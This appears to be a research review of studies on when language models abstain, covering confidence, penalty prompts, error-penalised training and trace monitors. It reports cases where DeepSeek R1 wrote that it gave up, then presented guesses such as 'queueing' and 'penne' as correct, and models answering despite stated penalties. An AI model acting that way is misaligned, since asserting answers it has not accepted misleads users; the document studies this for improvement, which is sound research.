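Some large thinking models write in their traces that they have failed, then answer anyway. Wu, Lucchetti and colleagues (2025), in *PhD Knowledge Not Required*, tested models on 594 word puzzles from a US radio programme, all of which listeners had solved. DeepSeek R1 got 36% right. It wrote "I give up" on 142 puzzles (24%), and Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so on 18 (3%).

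In one puzzle, the solver must find an eight-letter word of three syllables that has an "i" in each syllable but no "i" sound. The answer is "daiquiri". R1 wrote that it should probably say it didn't know, "but since I need to provide an answer", it would choose between "stirrup" and "queueing". It wrote that "stirrup" has too few syllables and that "queueing" is a stretch. Its final response presented "queueing" as the word that fits and defended it syllable by syllable, although further down it also described the answer as a stretch.

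On another puzzle, R1 tried several words, rejected them and gave up. It then answered with "penne" and "penné", which appeared nowhere in its trace, and incorrectly stated in its final response that they satisfied the puzzle.

These are guesses, because the trace shows that the model had not accepted any answer. Wu and colleagues gave the models only the text of each puzzle and did not tell them they had to answer. R1 presumably learned in training that it had to give one, which fits the scoring argument well.

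The models gave up after what Wu and colleagues describe as several minutes, so their answers weren't quick guesses. R1 also has trouble stopping. On 50 of the puzzles, it sometimes reached its 32,768-token limit while still reasoning. Its traces show that a model can register failure and answer anyway, but R1 is far from small, and the traces don't show that a small instruct model does the same when it replies in a few hundred tokens.

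### Does confidence drive abstention?

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use their confidence when deciding whether to abstain. They gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, an 80B Qwen model and a 671B DeepSeek model 1,000 SimpleQA questions, converted to multiple choice with four options each.

The experiment had four phases:

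1. The models answered with no option to abstain. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave its chosen option, adjusted to match how often such answers were right, and asked separately for a confidence rating.
2. The models saw the same questions again with a fifth option, to abstain, and a warning to be careful.
3. The researchers altered Gemma's internal activations to raise or lower its confidence.
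4. The prompt told the models to abstain below a stated confidence, which varied from 0% to 100%.

In phase 2, confidence from phase 1 predicted GPT-4o's abstentions better than the question's difficulty or topic did, with an effect about ten times as large. Kumaran and colleagues used this relationship to calculate the confidence at which each model was equally likely to answer or abstain: 77% for GPT-4o, 74.2% for DeepSeek and only 38.6% for Gemma 3 27B.

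Under the formula, Gemma answered as though the penalty for an error were about 0.6 points (0.386 ÷ 0.614), and GPT-4o as though it were about 3.3. Gemma's threshold of 38.6% is not far above the 25% accuracy of blind guessing among four options. When two models are equally unsure, one may therefore answer while the other abstains, which might explain some of the variation in how often small models abstain.

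The thresholds are approximate, because none of the models switched sharply from abstaining to answering. They also depend on the prompt. In phase 4, Gemma barely responded to the stated thresholds until the researchers reworded the instructions.

Phase 3 provides causal evidence that Gemma's confidence affects whether it abstains. Kumaran and colleagues averaged Gemma's activations on 25 questions where it strongly preferred an answer to abstaining, and on 25 where the preference was weak. They then pushed its activations on 500 other questions along the difference between the two averages. Gemma abstained on 28% of these questions without any push. The strongest push towards low confidence raised abstention to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

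This very large effect doesn't fully establish that confidence in the answer is the cause. The researchers defined high confidence partly by how little probability the model gave to abstaining, so we would expect their direction to affect abstention whether or not it represents the chance of being right. The same problem affects their estimate that 67% of the effect occurred through shifts in confidence, because those shifts include the probability of the abstention option.

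Gemma's accuracy on the questions it still answered also suggests that the push had little to do with correctness. That accuracy rose only from 53.7% to 59.2% as abstention rose from 7.0% to 66.5%, which implies that about half of the answers it withheld would have been right.

### Confidence in an answer and readiness to stand by it

A later study, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), examined what a model's stated confidence measures. It tested eight models, none of them small, including Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-4o. Four of the eight were thinking models. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence. In a separate step, it saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or reply "I don't know".

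Kumaran then calculated two AUROC values for the same ratings, one for predicting whether the model would stand by its answer and one for predicting whether the answer was right. Across 46 combinations of model, question set and prompt, the AUROC for standing by the answer was 0.16 higher on average. The probability a model assigned to its chosen option predicted both about equally well.

A gap like this could arise even if stated confidence were only an imprecise estimate of correctness. If the model abstains whenever its confidence is low, confidence will predict abstention better than it predicts correctness. To test this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the option probabilities could account for. In the models without a reasoning trace, the remainder still predicted whether the model abstained (median AUROC 0.64) but not whether its answer was correct (0.49). So stated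 confidence seems to contain something besides an estimate of correctness. The test is less conclusive for thinking models, because the probability of their final option is a poor measure of the evidence for the answer.

Probes of Gemma 4 31B gave a similar result. Immediately after the model answered, and before any mention of abstaining, its activations predicted whether it would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether its answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. Before it answered, the AUROCs were 0.68 and 0.53, so its activations then contained almost no usable information about whether its answer would be right.

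In every combination, models abstained 3 to 26 percentage points more often after wrong answers than after right ones. But a high confidence rating is weak evidence that an answer isn't a guess, since it partly reflects the model's tendency to endorse its own output.

### Ignoring a warning or getting none

A quick wrong answer could mean that the model registered the difficulty and answered anyway, or that nothing in it registered the difficulty at all. The evidence for small models comes from only one kind of question:

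| Finding | Sizes tested | Small models | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models answer too often despite a stated penalty | unpublished, all leading models | none | short factual questions |
| Traces carry a signal of solvability | 7B–14B | 3 of 5 | mathematics with no valid answer |
| A commit-abstain circuit | 3B–14B | 7 of 10 | questions with no available answer |
| "I give up" before an answer | large models only | none | solvable word puzzles |
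| Confidence drives abstention | 27B and larger | none | factual multiple-choice |
| Stated confidence tracks commitment | 27B and larger | none | factual and exam questions |

Only the two studies of unanswerable questions included small models. Their evidence suggests that models detect that a question is unanswerable, but too weakly to change their response. Both studies found a usable signal of this in models that still answered, and thinking models often abstained when interrupted, even though they did not abstain in their final responses.

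For problems that are solvable but too hard for the model, a weak or missing signal that its answer is wrong seems a more likely explanation. If the model had a clear signal, letting it abstain should remove mostly wrong answers. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of Kumaran and colleagues' questions, yet its accuracy rose only from 63.7% on all the questions to 69.1% on those it still answered. Better information was available, because option probabilities in the later study separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, though that is still well short of a clear signal.

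Small models probably do no better, since stated confidence only weakly predicted errors in the 7B models that Devic and colleagues tested. Wrong answers also tend to repeat, as they would if the models were making consistent mistakes.

Answering quickly may give a model fewer signs that a problem is beyond its ability. The solvability probe became more accurate as the trace went on, and R1 gave up only after a series of candidates had failed its checks. An instruct model that fills in a Sudoku grid straight away hasn't tried anything that could fail, so it may have no more sign of trouble than it would on an easy puzzle. Its answer would then be a guess only in the sense that it has little support.

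This remains an inference, because none of these studies measured a small model's confidence in its quick wrong answers to hard puzzles. The remedy depends on whether that confidence is lower than its confidence in right answers. If it is, the model needs a stricter confidence threshold for answering, which a penalty for errors could teach it. Otherwise, a stricter threshold would remove right and wrong answers alike.

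## Can small models be trained or prompted to abstain?

Training can make a small model abstain. One 1.7B model learned to decline about a fifth of a set of logic puzzles, and its wrong answers fell from 16% to 3% or less. Prompting alone is much less effective, especially on problems that are hard but solvable. Other methods don't change the model but look for signs of a wrong answer, either by asking the question twice or by monitoring the model as it works. They catch many wrong answers, but some of these methods need a long reasoning trace, which a model that answers quickly doesn't write.

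### Warnings in the prompt

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested whether a warning is enough to make models abstain. They gave 11 leading models grade-school word problems, medical exam questions and graduate-level science questions. All five versions of the prompt allowed "I don't know". Four also stated that a right answer would earn one point, abstaining would earn none, and a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, depending on the version.

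With a penalty of 100, a model that answered every question and got 95% right would average −4.05 points per question, so it would do better by always abstaining. Yet the models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong. On the 1,273 medical questions, no model abstained at any penalty.

In one response to a word problem, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that the question was ambiguous and that "I don't know" was the safest reply, but then gave a wrong number.

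How often GPT-4o abstains clearly depends on the prompt's wording and the type of question, so Mohamadi and colleagues' conclusion that prompts can't override training is too strong. On the science questions, the model's abstention rate rose from 5% with no stated penalty to 21% with a penalty of 100. Kumaran and colleagues got it to abstain on more than half of their factual questions. They told it, falsely, that some questions might have no correct option, and added that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

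None of the 11 models has a published size below 17 billion parameters. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts on 12 thinking models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. One prompt told the models to answer only if confident. On four sets of mathematics questions with missing information or other flaws, the models abstained on 0.5% to 12% of the questions with the prompt and 0.5% to 9% without it. The same prompt lowered accuracy on answerable science questions by 13 percentage points.

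A more specific instruction seems to work better on flawed questions. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, the prompt told models to make no assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if information was missing. On flawed elementary word problems, the abstention rate was 31% for the distilled 8B Llama model, 48% for the distilled 7B Qwen model and 80% for Qwen3-8B. Xie and colleagues used problems from the same collection, and the abstention rate with their confidence prompt averaged 10%. The samples and scoring differ, but probably not enough to explain the gap.

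Specific instructions to abstain don't seem to help when a problem is merely too hard. In *Stop Before You Fail*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) told four thinking models, including an 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, to admit when a mathematics problem was beyond them and outline an approach instead. The models almost never followed this instruction on the problems they failed.

### Training with a penalty for errors

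Mohamadi and colleagues propose putting the penalty into training, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. Ordinary reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers gives abstentions and wrong answers the same reward of 0. Reinforced Hesitation uses three rewards:

- +1 for a right answer;
- 0 for "I don't know";
- −λ for a wrong answer.

As with the scoring rules discussed earlier, the threshold for answering is λ/(1 + λ).

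Researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 Knights and Knaves puzzles and tested it on 10,000 others. Each puzzle describes five to seven islanders, who are either knights, who always tell the truth, or knaves, who always lie. The solver must use their statements to work out which islanders are knights and which are knaves. About a third of the puzzles were hard, with nested conditions such as "if A is a knave if and only if B is a knight, then...".

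The researchers trained a separate copy of the model for each of six values of λ. These are approximate results for five of them, some calculated from the copies' published scores under different penalties:

| λ | Confidence needed to answer | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 84% | 16% | almost none |
| 1 | 50% | 77.5% | 3% or less | 19.5% |
| 5 | 83% | 66% | 0.6% | about 33% |
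| 10 | 91% | at least 56% | below 1% | about 40% |
| 20 | 95% | almost none | almost none | almost all |

Raising λ from 0 to 1 reduced wrong answers by at least 13 percentage points and right answers by about 6. So the model would have solved roughly a third of the puzzles it declined, which is reasonable when the threshold is 50%. At λ = 5, the model gave up slightly more right answers than wrong ones, which is still worthwhile when the penalty for an error is five times the reward for a right answer.

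The models also abstained selectively, declining roughly 5% to 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of the hard ones when λ was between 1 and 5.

Training failed when the penalty for wrong answers was too high. The copy trained with λ = 20 abstained on almost every puzzle and so scored about zero. A much better policy was possible, since the λ = 10 copy averaged 0.56 points per puzzle even when a wrong answer lost 20 points. The λ = 10 copy nearly failed in the same way. About a quarter of the way through training, it was abstaining on 90% of puzzles, but it gradually went back to answering the easy ones.

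Training also shortened responses. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B hit the 4,096-token limit on about 90% of hard puzzles and 25% of easy ones. Within 100 training steps, it hit the limit less than 1% of the time. Average response length fell from more than 3,000 tokens to between 1,200 and 2,200, with higher penalties producing shorter responses.

Some abstentions may reflect a lack of tokens instead of a lack of ability. The prompt told the model to abstain if it couldn't reach a clear answer within about 4,000 tokens, and a response that hit the token cap lost 1.5λ points, more than an ordinary wrong answer.

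Repeated attempts support this caution. When the λ = 1 copy abstained, the researchers asked again, up to 64 times, and took the first answer it gave. The share of right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, while wrong answers stayed below 8%. The model eventually solved most of the puzzles it had first declined, so a single "I don't know" doesn't show that a problem is beyond its ability.

The experiment covers one model and one kind of puzzle. But Liquid AI's 8B model also gave far fewer wrong answers to factual questions after a training stage that rewarded abstention, so the benefit probably extends beyond logic puzzles.

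### Asking the question twice

*Second Guess* is a method for small models on multiple-choice questions that requires no training and no access to the model's internals. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Second Guess*, describe three steps:

1. Ask the question with its four options and record the answer.
2. Insert "I don't know" among the options at a random position and ask again.
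3. Keep the answer if it is the same both times. If it has changed to anything else, count the result as an abstention.

The reasoning is that a model that knows the answer should choose it whatever the other options are, while an unsure model may switch answers when the options change slightly.

Four instruct models (Granite 3.3 2B, Qwen3-4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B) each answered 100 questions from each of four sets, giving a single letter with no working. The models were offered "I don't know" as an option but chose it only 32 times in 1,600 attempts. Adding the option still changed half of the wrong answers, but only 16% of the right ones.

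Treating those changes as abstentions removed 322 of the 644 wrong answers, but also 149 of the 956 right ones. Of the remaining answers, 71% were right, up from 60%.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal compared this with three simpler methods. One just offers the extra option. Self-evaluation shows the model its own answer and asks whether it is correct. Entropy thresholding withholds an answer when the model's probabilities are unusually spread out. Their main measure, composite risk, is the share of questions on which the method either leaves a wrong answer or discards a right one:

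| Method | Wrong answers | Composite risk |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 40.3% | 40.3% |
| "I don't know" option only | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| Self-evaluation | 32.6% | 32.6% |
| Entropy thresholding with the extra option | 29.9% | 34.7% |
| Second Guess | 20.1% | 29.4% |

The advantage over self-evaluation is probably larger than it looks. The published accuracy figures imply that self-evaluation discarded about 90 correct answers, but its reported composite risk seems to exclude them. Including them would raise that risk to about 38%.

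Second Guess works less well on hard questions. On SuperGPQA, the graduate-level set, it reduced the number of wrong answers from 249 out of 400 to 101. But it also discarded 62 of the 151 right answers, and 53% of the answers it kept were wrong.

The models repeated half of all their wrong answers on the second question. If they had guessed at random among four options, they would have repeated only about a quarter, so many of these errors weren't random guesses, as with the repeated wrong answers described earlier. Some of the changed answers may also have little to do with doubt, because the new option moves those below it down by one letter, which could change the answer of a model that favours a particular letter.

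### Counting expressions of doubt

A program can also monitor the reasoning trace and stop the model when signs of doubt accumulate. Xie and colleagues compiled 102 phrases, such as "cannot determine", "missing information" and "educated guess", that appeared mainly when models worked on questions with missing information. They left out words like "maybe" and "wait", which also appear in ordinary reasoning. Their program checks the trace every 250 tokens and applies one of two rules.

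The first rule uses the density of these phrases, which is their number divided by the number of tokens so far. To set the threshold, the researchers run the model on answerable problems and record the highest density in each trace. With 200 traces and a target of stopping at most 5% of answerable questions, the threshold is the 191st lowest of the 200 values. This guarantees the target if new questions resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

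The second rule compares the number of phrases with the number expected from ordinary traces:

Z = (N − t/μ) / √(tσ²/μ³)

Here N is the number of phrases in the first t tokens, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the gap between phrases in answerable problems. Suppose both are 200 tokens. The expected number of phrases after 1,000 tokens is then 5, and a trace with 12 has a Z of about 3.1. If the program is set to check four times and the target is again 5%, it stops the model when Z is above about 2.2.

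On average across the 12 models, the two rules stopped responses to 47% to 75% of the flawed mathematics questions and 1% to 6% of the answerable ones. The 1% to 6% is an upper limit on the right answers lost, because some of the stopped responses would have been wrong. A cut-off based on length alone, calibrated in the same way, stopped responses to 9% to 62% of the flawed questions and up to 21% of the answerable ones.

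The density rule stopped Qwen3-8B on 67% to 86% of flawed questions and the distilled 7B Qwen model on 30% to 83%. These tests cover flawed questions, not problems that are too hard for the model. A model that makes an algebra mistake is unlikely to write "missing information", so such phrases may not help detect ordinary errors.

### Predicting failure on solvable problems

Zhang and colleagues tested monitors on mathematics problems that do have answers, which makes their study more relevant to the claim about small models. They define a model's capability boundary as the line between the problems it solves and those it fails under a given test. They tried two ways of detecting this boundary.

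The first counts confident phrases, such as "no mistake", and uncertain ones, such as "I'm not 100% sure", throughout the trace. If uncertain phrases dominate for long enough, the program stops the model and prompts it for a short outline of an approach.

The second method makes its prediction before the model writes anything. A linear classifier reads the model's hidden state (its internal activations) at the last token of the question. If the classifier predicts failure, the program inserts text stating that the problem is beyond the model, and the model then continues with an outline.

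These are the results for the 8B model:

| Method | Accuracy on all problems | Failed problems on which it abstained |
|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 76.9% | 0% |
| Instruction to admit difficulty | 76.9% | 0% |
| Counting phrases | 74.6% | 63.3% |
| Reading the hidden state | 73.8% | 97.9% |

Reading the hidden state thus lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, a loss of about 4% of the model's right answers. For the three larger models, neither method lowered accuracy by more than 0.9 points. Checking answers afterwards lost many more right answers. When asked whether its own answers were right, the 20B model rejected 46% of the wrong ones but also more than half of the right ones.

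The near-perfect detection probably depends on the mix of problems. The researchers combined easy and very hard benchmarks, so a classifier could do well just by recognizing the kind of problem. Its accuracy for the 8B model fell to 70–72% (guessing would give 50%) when they trained and tested it only on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The hidden state may therefore indicate general difficulty better than whether this particular model will fail.

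The phrase counts may also predict correctness less well than reported. Zhang and colleagues chose the phrases partly for how well they predicted right and wrong answers, which would inflate the results if they tested them on the same problems.

### Catching a model that stops by itself

Some of these methods can catch a model that stops long before its token limit. With a limit of about 64,000 tokens, the wrong answers from Zhang and colleagues' 8B thinking model averaged 5,096 tokens, about 8% of the limit, and none reached it. Both monitors still flagged the same share of the model's failures as they had under lower limits.

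A quick answer gives a monitor much less text to work with than a 5,000-token response. Xie and colleagues' rules first check a response at 250 tokens, so they can't stop one that ends sooner. Xie and colleagues attribute their low detection rate on elementary word problems to this limit. SmolLM2's Sudoku answers average 139 tokens, and an answer of that length would end before the first check. Checking every 100 tokens would catch more short responses, but it also made the density rule stop more responses to answerable questions.

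In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, monitoring worked better on models that run on than on models that finish with an invented answer. The researchers used their solvability probe to detect a flawed problem partway through the trace, then inserted a strict instruction not to guess and gave the model a chance to answer early. These are the shares of flawed competition problems that ended in each kind of failure:

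| Model | Invented answer, before → after | Ran to the limit, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled Llama, 8B | 27.8% → 15.7% | 55.3% → 23.4% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 25.0% → 14.8% | 53.9% → 11.3% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 16.6% → 12.4% | 36.3% → 12.3% |

Accuracy on answerable problems changed little, ranging from a loss of 2.5 percentage points for the 7B model to a gain of 0.7 for Qwen3-8B. The instruction was essential, because letting the models finish early without it made invented answers more common than they were with no intervention. Cutting a response short can therefore make a model guess when it would otherwise have kept generating.

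Methods that don't need a reasoning trace are the better candidates for very quick answers. Second Guess works on single-letter answers, and a classifier that reads the question's hidden state makes its prediction before the model writes anything. But Second Guess needs a list of options, and Zhang and colleagues tested their classifier only on thinking models. Neither has been shown to work on an instruct model that fills in a Sudoku grid without showing its work. Reinforced Hesitation changes the model itself, so it needs no monitor, but it was tested only on a model that reasons at length.

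### From easy problems to harder ones

A method that works on one set of problems may fail on a harder set, either by missing errors or by stopping the model when it would have been right. Xie and colleagues tested this by setting up their density rule and a probe of the model's activations on GSM8K, then applying both to other questions. The table gives the share of answerable questions on which each method wrongly stopped the model. The harder sets include competition problems and college mathematics:

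| Model | Density rule, similar problems | Density rule, harder problems | Probe, similar problems | Probe, harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 6% | 4–5% | 6% | 35–38% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 5% | 1–4% | 7% | 35–44% |

The probe seems to have learned something about easy problems that doesn't hold for harder ones. The density rule carried over much better within mathematics. On science questions, it still rarely stopped answerable ones but caught only about a third of the flawed ones. Part of that drop comes from the test, because some questions remained answerable after the researchers removed their context.

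Zhang and colleagues found that their classifier learned little from GSM8K because the models failed so few of its problems. A classifier trained on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, flagged every problem that the 8B model failed on GSM8K and AIME. But Zhang and colleagues don't report how many solvable problems it flagged in that test, and a classifier that flagged everything would also have caught every failure.

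Reinforced Hesitation also doesn't test whether a model learns to abstain on problems harder than those it was trained on. Mohamadi and colleagues trained the model on both easy and hard puzzles and tested it on new puzzles of the same kinds, so it had already been penalized for errors at the difficulty where it needed to abstain. A model trained only on the easy puzzles would have made fewer mistakes to learn from and might well keep answering the hard ones.
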